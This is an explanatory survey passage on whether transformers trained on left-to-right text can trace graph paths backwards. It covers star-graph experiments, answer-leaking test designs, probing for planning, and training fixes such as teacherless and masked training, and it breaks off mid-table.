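# Reverse reasoning in transformers: can models trained on forward sequences trace a chain backwards from its end?

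## What it means to trace a chain backwards

Backward tracing means solving a problem made of linked steps by starting at the last step, finding the one that leads into it, and repeating this until reaching the first. Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and they learn mostly by predicting text from left to right. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this training can also teach a model to work from right to left. Much of the evidence comes from small puzzles, because the experimenter knows exactly how many steps each answer takes.

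### One graph from both ends

The usual puzzle is the star graph, in which several separate arms leave one start node and the solver must name the arm that ends at a given end node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small one with ten numbered nodes. Node 4 is the start and node 7 is the end:

```
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
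```

The solver gets only the nine links in random order, for example 5→10, 2→7, 4→9, 1→3, 4→8, 10→6, 9→1, 4→5, 8→2, together with the two nodes 4 and 7. It has to produce the path 4, 8, 2, 7. The question gives the 4, and once the solver has written 8, the rest is determined because only one link leaves 8 and only one leaves 2. The only choice is the leading node, the first node after the start, which could be 9, 8 or 5.

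A solver going forwards from 4 can't tell which of the three links leads to 7, since they all look alike. It can try one arm at a time, following 9 to 1 to 3, then 5 to 10 to 6, going back after each wrong end and reaching 7 on the last try, after nine look-ups. Or it can advance along all three arms together, reaching 9, 8 and 5, then 1, 2 and 10, then 3, 7 and 6. That takes only three rounds, but the solver has to keep the three trails apart and remember which leading node each came from.

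Going backwards, the solver looks for a link that ends in 7 and finds only one, 2→7. The only link that ends in 2 is 8→2, and the only link that ends in 8 is 4→8, which begins at the start, 4. The solver therefore needs three look-ups and makes no wrong turns. A solver that already knows every arm has three links can stop after two look-ups, because the third only confirms the answer.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, work out the general case. With *k* arms of *m* links each, trying one arm after another can take up to *k* × *m* steps. Following all arms together takes *m* rounds with *k* trails to hold, and tracing back from the end takes *m* steps with one trail. For ten arms of twenty links, a forward solver that goes arm by arm can take up to 200 steps, while a backward solver takes 20. A forward solver that follows all the arms together is as fast as the backward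 solver, but it must hold ten trails instead of one. Two arms are an exception, because a forward solver can try one and, if it ends in the wrong place, pick the other without tracing it.

Which direction is easier to trace depends on the shape of the graph. In a chain or a tree, every node except the start has one link leading in, so the path backwards never forks. In a tree, the path forwards can fork because a node may have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats finding the path from root to goal as the harder task, and its model first finds the path from goal to root and then reverses it. If many chains merged into one end node, forwards would be the easier direction.

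### How a transformer handles the list

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, here, node numbers and the markers between them. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector. Part of it comes from a small network that works on one position at a time, and the rest comes from attention, the only mechanism that moves information between positions.

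Attention works by matching. For each position, the layer computes a score against the other positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies over a mixture of the other vectors in those proportions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write a simplified version as

attention(X) = softmax(mask(X W Xᵀ)) X

Here X is a table with one vector per row, W is a learned matrix that determines which vectors match, and softmax turns scores into weights. The causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it was supposed to predict.

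The causal mask doesn't prevent a transformer from working backwards. The nine links and the question all come before the answer, so the position that produces the answer can use every link, in any order. The mask does restrict positions inside the list. For example, the computation at 8→2 can depend on 2→7 only if 2→7 comes earlier in the list. Frydenlund (2025) found in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that this restriction accounts for some of the task's difficulty, because the model needs a separate routing rule for each order.

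After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. "Forward" refers to the direction through the layers, not along a chain. Writing 4, 8, 2, 7 takes four forward passes, and nearly all the difficulty is in the pass that must produce 8.

Within that pass, the number of layers limits how many steps back the model can trace. All the look-ups in one layer happen at the same time, using the previous layer's output. The model must find 2→7 before it can look up what leads into 2, so the second look-up has to wait for the next layer. This gives a rule of thumb of about one step back per layer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found something close to this in a six-layer model that they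 trained on trees of 16 nodes. The first layer attaches the identity of each link's first node to its second node, and the remaining layers can then climb from the goal one link at a time, up to five links.

It is only a rule of thumb. For longer paths, the same model traces several segments at once, at different positions, and joins them at the end. Frydenlund's 2025 paper cites a theoretical result that the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the arm's length. Roughly, this is because once every node's position holds the node before it, the next layer can fetch the node two back, and the layer after that the node four back.

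A model can also take more steps by writing them down. If it writes 7, 2, 8, 4 before its answer, each step gets its own forward pass. Yang and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn to solve trees this way.

The standard objective for training these weights is next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token from all the tokens before it. Training minimises the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. During training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if it would have written different ones itself. This is called teacher forcing. In the example, the model has to predict 2 from the question plus 4, 8, even if it would have written 4, 5 on its own. It can therefore get the 2 right by looking up the link that leaves 8, a one-edge shortcut that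 involves no backward tracing.

A model that has learned only the shortcut scores well by this measure. With three arms, its loss is log 3, about 1.1, at the leading node and close to zero at every other node of the answer. When it has to generate the path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, even if it is the wrong one.

### Tracing, recalling and planning towards an end

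The star graph tests whether a model can trace links given in the prompt. Papers on "reverse" or "backward" reasoning also study two other abilities, and readers often treat results for one as results for another.

One of these is recalling a fact in the opposite direction from how it was learned. Suppose a training text states that Marta Oval designed the Tessel Bridge, and a user later asks who designed it. The prompt contains no list of links for attention to search, so the model has to produce the name from its weights with only the bridge as a cue, and it was trained only on the step from the name to the bridge. Models often fail at this even when the task involves a single fact and no chain, a problem known as the reversal curse.

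Tracing a chain backwards can also mean writing earlier words or steps to suit an end that the writer has chosen. A poet who wants a line to finish on "night" picks the words before it to fit. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, use the example of a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The novelist must settle the backstory before writing the conflict. They conjecture that a model trained from left to right would produce arbitrary conflicts and contrived resolutions, but concede that this is not straightforward to test. In a case like this, the end is not in the question and many beginnings would lead to it, so there is no unique predecessor to look up.

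Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. The attention heads that Brinkmann and colleagues describe match the current node against the second node of each link in the prompt. Without links in the prompt, they have nothing to match, so a model that traces star graphs perfectly may still be unable to name the designer of the bridge. A model that has met every fact in both directions can answer the reverse question by recall and still fail to trace a chain through nine shuffled links. A well-prepared rhyme is evidence that the model settled on a word early, but not that it went through a series of earlier links one by one.

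The failures may still have a common cause. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) attributes both the reversal curse and the star-graph failure to which tokens a model learns to predict from which others. If that is right, one change in training might help with both, though each would need its own test.

### Backward chaining before transformers

Several papers call backward tracing "backward chaining", a term from symbolic AI, the branch of AI that works with explicit rules. MYCIN, a program that a group at Stanford began in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections, stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if A, then B". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its developers, explains the two directions with the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Forward chaining starts from the known fact A, derives B, and from B derives C. Backward chaining starts with the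 goal of finding out about C. It finds the rule that would yield C and takes that rule's condition, B, as the new goal. It then finds the rule that would yield B and asks the user whether A is true. The conclusion is equally valid either way. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which suited it because it had to gather its evidence during the consultation.

A star graph fits this scheme if one reads the link 2→7 as "if 2, then 7". Brinkmann and colleagues borrowed the term "backward chaining" from the symbolic literature to describe the climb they saw inside their model. But MYCIN's programmers wrote the backward strategy into the program, whereas a transformer that traces backwards must have learned to do so in training.

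### The dispute over left-to-right training

Both sides accept that a transformer could trace a star graph backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who hold the pessimistic view, note that a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences. They also successfully trained the same kinds of network to write the path in reverse, from the end node to the start. But they doubt that training on forward paths will find the backward solution. After training on 200,000 forward examples, a small transformer, a larger pretrained one and Mamba, a different kind of network, all picked the right arm about as often as random guessing would.

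They argue that the model soon learns to predict every later node with the shortcut, so it could learn backward tracing only from the leading node. Learning it from that one token is hard. Suppose each look-up could be any of ten operations, one of which is "find the node before this one". Three look-ups in a row then allow 1,000 combinations, and getting two of the three right works no better than getting none right, because the output is arbitrary either way. In this argument, learning is a blind search with no partial credit, and only experiments can show how closely real training resembles that.

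By contrast, Frydenlund showed in 2024 that a small transformer trained with ordinary teacher forcing solved graphs of two to five arms in every run, provided that the question came before the graph and the links of each arm stayed together in order. With fully shuffled links, it failed in every run. The successful runs are weaker evidence of backward tracing because, as Frydenlund noted in 2025, a model can solve the ordered version by counting back a fixed number of positions from the end node. The 2025 experiments keep the links shuffled but hide or replace some of the answer tokens during training, which sometimes prevents the model from relying on them. The model can then learn small graphs, though it succeeds less often as the arms get longer or more numerous. Frydenlund concludes that the general criticism of next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

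More recent work reports both failure and success. Huang and colleagues trained models by next-token prediction on star graphs with two arms of five nodes, and accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they added. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch that learned the task with three links per arm, but its accuracy fell to chance with four. The shortest arms that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried had four links, so their results agree with those of Xu and colleagues where the two overlap.

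Xu and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing what a network can compute from what it learns without help during training. They trained each model on arms of a single length. In earlier experiments by others, which mixed short and long chains, small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one forward pass. A longer chain needs only another round of the same look-up, so a model trained on short chains early on can extend what it has learned to longer ones. If all the chains are long, the model must get every look-up right before its guesses improve at all.

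## How to test backward tracing without giving the answer away

Whether a model seems able to trace backwards depends a good deal on the design of the test. A clue in the prompt, the scoring or the training data can give away the answer, so that a model scores well without tracing anything. Other designs can make a learnable task look impossible.

### The star graph as text

A star graph with *k* arms of *m* links has *k* × *m* + 1 nodes, because the arms share only the start. The experimenter gives each node a random number and writes out the graph as a list of links. In the format that Frydenlund used in 2025, the ten-node example with start 4 and end 7 becomes 32 tokens:

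```
/ 4 7 ? 5 10 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 1 3 | 4 8 | 10 6 | 9 1 | 4 5 | 8 2 | =
```

The question is between the slash and the question mark, a bar ends each link, and the answer 4, 8, 2, 7 follows the equals sign. Definitions of arm length differ between papers. Frydenlund includes the start node, so an arm of length five in those papers has four links, and Xu and colleagues would call its length four.

### Reading the next node off one link

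Suppose the experimenter scores the answer one token at a time and supplies the correct earlier tokens each time, as in training. The model has 4, 8 in front of it and must produce the next node. The one-edge shortcut takes three steps:

1. Take the last node, 8.
2. Find the link in the list that has 8 in first place, which is 8 2.
3. Output the second node of that link, 2.

The same steps lead from 2 to 7. The shortcut never uses the end node in the question, and it works however thoroughly the experimenter shuffles the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a transformer can carry it out with an induction head, a simple, well-known attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next.

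A model that uses only this shortcut has to guess the leading node, but its average accuracy over the four tokens of the answer is still 83 per cent. Averaging over tokens can also make a harder problem look easier. With five arms of fourteen links, the average rises to 95 per cent, although the model now picks the right arm only one time in five.

One way to avoid giving the answer away is to have the model generate the path from its own output and count an answer only if the whole path is right. Another is to score only the leading node. Xu and colleagues also train on the leading node alone, so the model can't use the shortcut in training or testing. Frydenlund's 2024 experiments supply the correct earlier tokens during testing but count only whole paths. This is safe because, if every prediction is right given the correct earlier tokens, a model that always outputs its most probable token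 will produce the same path on its own.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also test for the shortcut. They give the model a randomly chosen neighbour of the start node as its first step and check whether it follows that arm to the end, even if the arm leads to the wrong place. On almost all their graphs it did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. This shows that the model has the shortcut, but not that it can't trace backwards, since a model that traced perfectly might still look up the later nodes. Only the model's own choice of first node can distinguish a model that traces backwards from one that has only the shortcut.

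Huang and colleagues remove the shortcut by changing the graph to a binary tree. The path can fork at every node before the goal, so the node just revealed no longer determines the next one.

Letting a model write out its steps can also give away the answer. If the task is to write the path from the end node to the start, each new node again takes a single look-up. Passing such a test shows that a model can trace backwards in writing, but is little evidence that it can do so within one forward pass. For this reason, Xu and colleagues switched off the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, when they tested it. They dropped Qwen 2.5-7B from their tests of untrained prompting because it kept writing out its reasoning despite instructions not to.

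### Clues in the layout

If the list goes arm by arm, a model can count back from the end node instead of following links. In 4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7 |, the leading node is six tokens before the end node, as in any arm of three links. Shuffling all the links removes this clue, but it also makes the task harder for another reason, the causal mask. To separate the two effects, Frydenlund's 2025 paper includes a third arrangement that keeps each arm's links in their original order but scatters them among the links of the other arms. The model then has no fixed distance to count back, but information can still flow along the arm. The small transformer could learn the task in this arrangement.

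Arms of unequal length give the answer away more subtly. Suppose the correct arm has ten links and the only other arm has two. A model can rule out the short arm by following it for two steps, then choose the other. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) measure difficulty by "lookahead", which is the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong path, whichever is shorter. The example above has a lookahead of two. When they generated graphs at random, most had a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on graphs with a lookahead of five. Giving all the arms of a star graph the same length solves this, because the lookahead is then the full length of an arm.

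The arms also need at least three links. With two, the link that contains the end node also contains the answer. Xu and colleagues leave out two-link arms for that reason.

A model can also get clues by counting how often each number appears. An end node appears once in the list, a middle node twice, and the start once for every arm. Frydenlund found that models do learn to pick out the end nodes by counting. This doesn't reveal the answer in a star graph with equal arms, since every arm has one end node and they all look alike, but it can reveal a lot in a less regular graph. Saparov and colleagues were also wary of the star shape itself, in which the start is the only node with no link leading in and every other node has exactly one. Their "balanced" generator therefore begins with a correct path of the chosen length and adds wrong branches that are equally long or one link longer. It then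 attaches a chain that leads into the start node, adds extra nodes with up to three links in and up to three out, and renumbers everything at random.

Random node numbers stop a model from learning, say, that low numbers sit near the start, but they don't rule out memorisation if the graphs are small. With two arms of three links and only seven numbers, there are 5,040 different questions, and the links of each can appear in 720 orders. A training set of 100,000 would include every question about twenty times, in different orders. Saparov and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both generate their test problems first and discard any training problem that matches one. However, comparing exact strings of tokens misses matches where the same graph has its links in another order. Sorting the links before comparing catches these duplicates.

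Huang and colleagues also warn that, with half a million examples and a large enough model, ordinary next-token prediction might memorise every possible problem on their graphs and score perfectly on a test that contains nothing new. They prefer to compare training methods where data or model size is limited. Their smallest graphs, which have two arms of two links and labels from ten numbers, allow 725,760 possible prompts, and they trained on a million generated examples. Unless they filtered those examples, most test problems drawn the same way would already have appeared in training. Larger graphs avoid this because they allow too many possible prompts for any training set to cover.

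A small, fixed training set can cause the opposite error. The model memorises the training graphs and scores at chance on new ones, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that it can't learn the task. In experiments from 2025, Frydenlund guarded against this by generating new graphs throughout training.

### Facts the model may already have met

When the links are in the weights, pretraining may already have given the answer away. Suppose someone teaches a pretrained model that a certain actor is the son of a certain woman, then asks for the woman's son. If the model answers correctly, the experimenter usually can't tell whether it worked out the answer from the new fact or had seen the reverse statement in pretraining.

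Tests usually use invented entities, so that the model can't already have learned about them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, use four such data sets, with sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and descriptions of fictional celebrities. For one of the four, they also train the model from scratch, so it has no knowledge from earlier training.

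Invented entities create a new difficulty. In the fourth data set, a fact has the form A > B, where > stands for some relation, and the reverse question is B <. A model that has never seen < can't know that it means the inverse of >, so its failure would show only that it hadn't been taught the notation. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore teach most facts in both directions, which gives the model plenty of evidence that the two signs are inverses. They teach a held-out set of facts in the forward direction only, then test whether the model can name the source when given the reverse question.

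The data set has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse. That makes 20,000 facts, or 40,000 sequences counting both directions. The researchers withhold the reverse sequences of 200 facts and train on the remaining 39,800. A model that has learned that the relations are reversible has enough information to answer the 200 questions, while one that has only memorised sequences has never seen the ones it needs. The sentence data sets follow the same plan but include a smaller share of the reverses. In the "femp" set, 40 per cent of the forward training sentences come with their reverse.

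An experimenter must also report the direction in which the model learned each link. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) tests transformers that store star graphs in their weights instead of reading them from the prompt. A transformer that had learned only the reversed links did fairly well at writing paths from end to start but failed at forward paths. Writing the reversed paths took no planning, because the model recalled one trained link after another. A reader who didn't know the training direction could mistake this for backward tracing.

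### Future tokens as targets and as inputs

Several training methods deliberately expose the model to later parts of the answer. This is legitimate if the later tokens serve only as targets. Targets shape the weights during training but are absent from the test input, where they would give the model a clue.

Huang and colleagues train a model with several outputs that predict tokens at different distances ahead. At test time, they use only the first output, which predicts the next token, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. Any gain over standard training must then come from what the weights have learned.

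Other methods put later tokens into the input during training, and the experimenter has to remove them for the test. In one of Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, the training question includes several nodes from the correct arm instead of just the end node. At test the model gets only the end node, because the other nodes might include the leading node or one a single link away from it. The Belief State Transformer also learns from text that follows the current position, so it has to run with that input empty at test.

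Coda-Forno and colleagues train a model on two copies of each fact, the first with some words blanked out and the second in full. The model learns to fill the blank from the words around it. At test, they ask the plain reverse question, with no blank or special marker, so that the model has to answer in the same form as one with ordinary training.

### How far above chance is far enough

In a star graph with *k* arms, guessing among the leading nodes is right one time in *k*. This makes raw accuracies hard to compare, since 70 per cent is modest with two arms and impressive with ten. Xu and colleagues convert accuracy to a skill score:

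skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A skill score of zero means the model does no better than guessing among the arms, and a score of one means it is always right. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. The score can fall below zero, typically when a model hasn't learned to answer with one of the start node's neighbours.

A model can also score above chance by luck, so Xu and colleagues accept a result only if the probability of a guesser doing at least as well is at most one in 100,000. With ten arms and only 100 questions, which is all they could afford for the OpenAI models, a model must score at least 26 per cent to pass, where chance is 10 per cent. With 2,048 questions the required margin is much smaller. A model that passes is doing better than guessing but may still get most questions wrong, so for each setting Frydenlund reports both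 the share of runs that beat chance by at least ten percentage points and the share that exceed 95 per cent accuracy.

Runs of the same experiment can differ widely. Each starts from different random weights, and on this task a model tends either to solve the problem almost completely or to stay at chance. The share of successful runs is therefore more informative than the mean accuracy. If two of five runs solve a five-arm graph and three guess, the mean accuracy is 52 per cent, though no single run scores close to that.

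Too few runs can also produce a false negative. When Frydenlund tried one of the new training methods in something close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's original set-up, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. If each run had a 15 per cent chance of success, three runs would all fail 61 per cent of the time, and eleven runs would all fail 17 per cent of the time. Frydenlund used eleven runs per setting in 2024 and five in 2025. Huang and colleagues used three. That is enough for their star graphs, where the gap between 50 and 100 per cent is easy to see, but few for detecting smaller differences.

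### Decoding a future word does not show that the model uses it

Some researchers look for planning in a model's activations (its internal vectors) instead of in its answers. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a word the model will write later from the activations at one position. Under the definition in *ParaScopes* (2025), a model plans a stretch of text if someone can decode information about that text from its activations before the model writes it.

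Successfully predicting a model's later output from its early activations with a probe is too weak a standard for planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the early activations, yet the task requires no planning. They add that probes are known to pick up information that the model never uses.

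Rhyming couplets show how a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model may write a second line that ends in "night". A probe can often predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break between them, but attention may simply have copied information about "fright" there without any later step using it. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* by replacing those activations with ones from a run on a line with a different rhyme. If the model uses what is stored at the line break, its second line should switch to the other rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this happened up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never happened, although the probe had also worked well on them. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the word "fright" itself.

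Even a successful replacement shows only that the stored information affects the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also require that it affect the words before the rhyme, because that is where working back from a goal would show. For example, a model that has settled on "accountant" should write "an" before it rather than "a". In "the capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin early and need that representation to write the name, but it would have written "is" anyway. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same requirement by suppressing the internal feature that represents the future word, letting the model write the text again, and counting the case as planning only if the words leading up to it change.

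Changing activations can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis, so these tests need a control. Hanna and Ameisen found that boosting the features for the planned word improved the model's choice between "a" and "an", while boosting randomly chosen features did not.

### Two complete tests

When the chain is in the prompt, the test can use star graphs with five arms of four links. Each graph has 21 nodes and 20 links, and its prompt takes 65 tokens in the format above. Every graph gets a new numbering of its nodes from 1 to 21, and all its links are shuffled. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible questions, so the model cannot memorise them all. The experimenter can first generate 2,048 graphs for validation and 2,048 for the test, then produce training graphs as needed, discarding any whose sorted links match those of a reserved graph. The model outputs one token, the leading node,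 with no written steps.

Guessing scores 20 per cent on average. By the standard of Xu and colleagues, a model beats guessing if it answers about 489 of the 2,048 questions correctly, or 24 per cent. A sensible bar for having solved the task is 95 per cent. Researchers should run the test eleven times and report every result. To check for leaks, they should repeat it with the end node hidden. The prompt then doesn't identify the correct arm, so any score above 20 per cent means that something else reveals it. Even if a model scores high in the main test, researchers need to look inside it to tell whether it traced the chain backwards or followed all five arms forwards at once.

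A test on stored facts can use 1,000 invented names and 20 relations, with each relation pairing every name with exactly one other so that a reverse question has one right answer. The reverses of ten facts per relation, 200 in all, are withheld, and the model trains on the other 39,800 sequences. The test then consists of the 200 reverse questions in plain form and the 200 matching forward questions, which are needed because a model that never learned the facts can't be expected to reverse them. A pretrained model should also get the reverse questions before training, to confirm that it starts at chance.

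The safer chance level is 10 per cent, because the pairing leaves a clue. For each relation, training has shown 990 of the 1,000 names as answers to reverse questions, so a model that kept track could narrow the choice to the remaining ten. This puts the threshold at about 41 correct answers out of 200, whereas with blind guesses among all 1,000 names, even five would be very unlikely to be luck. These questions cover a single step. A chain can be tested by asking for the source of a source, withholding the reverse of both facts from training, and allowing no written step in between.

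## Small models trained to find the path to a given end node

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested backward tracing on star graphs with 9 to 81 nodes. The smallest had two arms of four links. The others had two arms of 19 links, or 5, 10 or 20 arms of four links. For each shape, they generated 200,000 training graphs, numbered the nodes at random from 0 to 99, shuffled the links and put the question after them.

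They trained three networks on this data. The first was a 12-layer transformer that started from random weights. The second was GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. The third was a 12-layer Mamba network, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The table gives the percentage of new graphs for which each network wrote the whole path correctly.

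| Graph | Chance | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 4 links | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 arms, 19 links | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 arms, 4 links | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 arms, 4 links | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 20 arms, 4 links | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

With 20 arms, the networks struggled to fit even the training graphs, which explains the zeros. On the other shapes, they reproduced the training paths perfectly but did no better than guessing on new graphs, so they must have memorised the leading node of each training graph. Some networks memorise first and start to generalise only much later, so Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the networks that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, but these never generalised.

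When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct leading node, the small transformer followed arms of up to 40 nodes almost without error. It went wrong only at the leading node, so its failure did not come from errors building up during writing, a common criticism of next-token prediction. The criticism is that small error rates compound, so a model that gets each token wrong 1 per cent of the time has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

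The one-edge shortcut could cause this in two ways. Learning it might leave the weights in a state from which backward tracing is hard to learn, or it might only make the later nodes useless as training targets. To separate the two, Bachmann and Nagarajan retrained GPT-2 Large to output only the leading node, which left no shortcut to learn. It still scored 50.2 per cent with two arms of four links and 18.9 per cent with five arms. The leading node is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut, and once a network has the shortcut, the rest of the path doesn't help.

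### Training without the correct prefix

If the later nodes could help but the shortcut wastes them, then blocking the shortcut should make the task easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried this with "teacherless" training, a method that other researchers had proposed for generating text faster. The targets stay the same, but a meaningless dummy token replaces every answer token in the input. In the ten-node example from the first section, the network sees the links, the question and a row of identical dummies, and has to output 4, 8, 2, 7. In symbols, training maximises

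Σᵢ log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *p*, $, $, …, $)

where *p* inside the brackets is the prompt, *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the path and $ is the dummy. The network also gets dummies at test time, so it never sees its own earlier output.

GPT-2 Large succeeded on four graph shapes, writing at least 97.8 per cent of paths correctly with two arms of four or nine links and with five or ten arms of four links. It scored zero with two arms of 19 links and with 20 arms. The small transformer solved only the smallest graphs, and Mamba solved none. The models that failed scored zero rather than chance because a network without the shortcut can't follow even a wrong arm to its end.

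The order in which GPT-2 Large learned the nodes is the best evidence of backward tracing in these experiments. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the network to learn the node before the end node first, since one look-up finds it, and then to learn each earlier node once it had learned the one after it. On graphs with five arms, accuracy did rise earlier for nodes nearer the end. By the time such a network outputs the leading node, it must have worked out the rest of the path and stored it internally.

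A milder version of the effect appeared in three-digit addition. Carries move from right to left, so a network learns addition from fewer examples if it writes the sum backwards. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than the standard method, though more than reversing the digits did.

However, teacherless training both blocks the shortcut and makes predicting each later node a shorter version of the problem, because finding the node before the end node is the first step towards finding the leading node. These experiments can't show which change mattered. Arvid Frydenlund's two papers are largely about that question.

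### One useful target in each answer

In 2024, Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with a six-layer transformer and two million graphs. None of the 11 runs learned the forward path on graphs with two to five arms. Every run learned the reversed path, and none learned to predict the leading node when it was the only target.

Frydenlund's 2025 paper explains the failure by looking at what the network can learn from each target. In the answer 4, 8, 2, 7, the network can copy the 4 and the 7 from the question, because they always appear in the same places. It gets the 2 with the shortcut. Only the 8 requires backward tracing. An arm of 14 links has 15 targets, but still only one is useful. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration", meaning that extra correct information in the input spoils targets the network could otherwise have learned from.

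Memorisation is one of two difficulties found in the 2024 experiments that have little to do with the shortcut. With 100 possible node numbers, even two arms of four links allow about 10¹⁸ different questions, so the network almost never sees the same graph with two different end nodes. It can therefore tie the answer to any accidental feature of the graph and ignore the end node. To prevent this, Frydenlund added a copy of each graph with a different end node. Successful runs rose from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11 when the graph had four arms, each arm's links were in order and the question came at the end. When the links were fully shuffled, the copies reduced memorisation, but no run solved the task.

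The other difficulty is the causal mask. Frydenlund tried an encoder-decoder, a network that reads the prompt without a mask and then writes its answer from left to right. With ordinary teacher forcing, fully shuffled links and two extra copies of each graph, it solved graphs with three arms in 5 of 11 runs. A network with no mask anywhere, trained by hiding random parts of the answer, did better. The larger version solved graphs of two to five arms in nearly every run.

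The encoder-decoder result shows that teacher forcing on forward paths doesn't rule out learning the task, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary language model, with a causal mask throughout, can learn it too. Frydenlund wrote a solution in a small programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers, which proves that such a model can represent one. The causal mask makes the separate routing rules necessary in this program, which may be why models don't easily learn it.

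### Making the problem come in smaller pieces

For the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund used a transformer with a causal mask, eight layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 64 numbers. The question came first, and the node numbers ran only as high as the graph needed. The program generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million per run, which is 500 times as much data as in the original experiments. Each setting had five runs. With no other change, every run stayed at chance, even on graphs of nine nodes. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that the failure isn't due to a shortage of examples.

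It also made the settings hard to tune, because a researcher can't tell a good learning rate from a bad one if every run scores at chance. Frydenlund therefore tuned the settings on the easier arrangement that scatters each arm's links but keeps them in order, and used the same settings everywhere else.

The changes that then worked all added easier cases to training. To find 8 in the example, the network has to look up which node leads into 7, then which node leads into 2. If training also includes cases that need only the first look-up, the network can learn that step and then extend it. Frydenlund calls this subtask decomposition, and supplied the easier cases in several ways.

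Masking replaces some of the correct answer tokens in the input with a placeholder or a random wrong node during training. If 8 is missing, the shortcut can't produce 2, but the network can find 2 by looking up what leads into 7, which is the first of the two look-ups it needs for 8. If an earlier node on the arm is still visible, the network may instead count forwards from it. Frydenlund thinks it is unclear how much forward practice helps with tracing backwards.

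Normally the question gives the start and the end of the arm. In this training variant, it gives the start and a random other node on the arm, and the network must still write the whole arm. In the example, the network copies the second node of the question if it is 8, needs one look-up if it is 2, and needs two if it is 7. At test, the question always gives the end node.

*Varied arm lengths.* The training graphs included arms of every length up to a maximum, so the model trained on short problems as well as long ones. The tests used the same mix of lengths.

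Frydenlund trained on split trees and tested on star graphs. Suppose 4 leads to 8, 8 leads to 2 and 11, 2 leads to 7, and 11 leads only to 12. The end node is 7, and the network must write the dead-end branch before the one containing 7: 4, 8, 11, 12, 2, 7. After 8, it has to work out which branch contains 7 to write the other one first. The shortcut can't produce 2 after 12, because 12 has no outgoing link. Each fork is like a small star graph with two arms. One training graph in ten was an ordinary star graph, because the paths in the trees were all shorter than those in the test.

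*Ranking into the future.* This method adds a second training objective to next-token prediction. At each position, the network must give a higher score to the next node than to the one after it, and so on to the end of the arm. For every pair in which node *j* should rank above node *k*, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (score*ⱼ* − score*ₖ*))

which is zero once *j* leads by at least one. In the example, the position that outputs 8 must rank 8 above 2 and 2 above 7. It must also rank all the nodes on the correct arm above all the others, which Frydenlund found crucial. This gives the network a reason to work out 2 and 7 before it writes anything. The extra objective applies to an inner layer, so Frydenlund added a ninth layer, and it plays no part at test time.

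The next table shows the percentage of runs that got more than 95 per cent of paths right. The links are fully shuffled in every row except the second. A dash means that Frydenlund reported no runs of that size.

| Change in training | 2 arms, 4 links | 5 arms, 4 links | 2 arms, 6 links | 5 arms, 6 links | 2 arms, 8 links | 5 arms, 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
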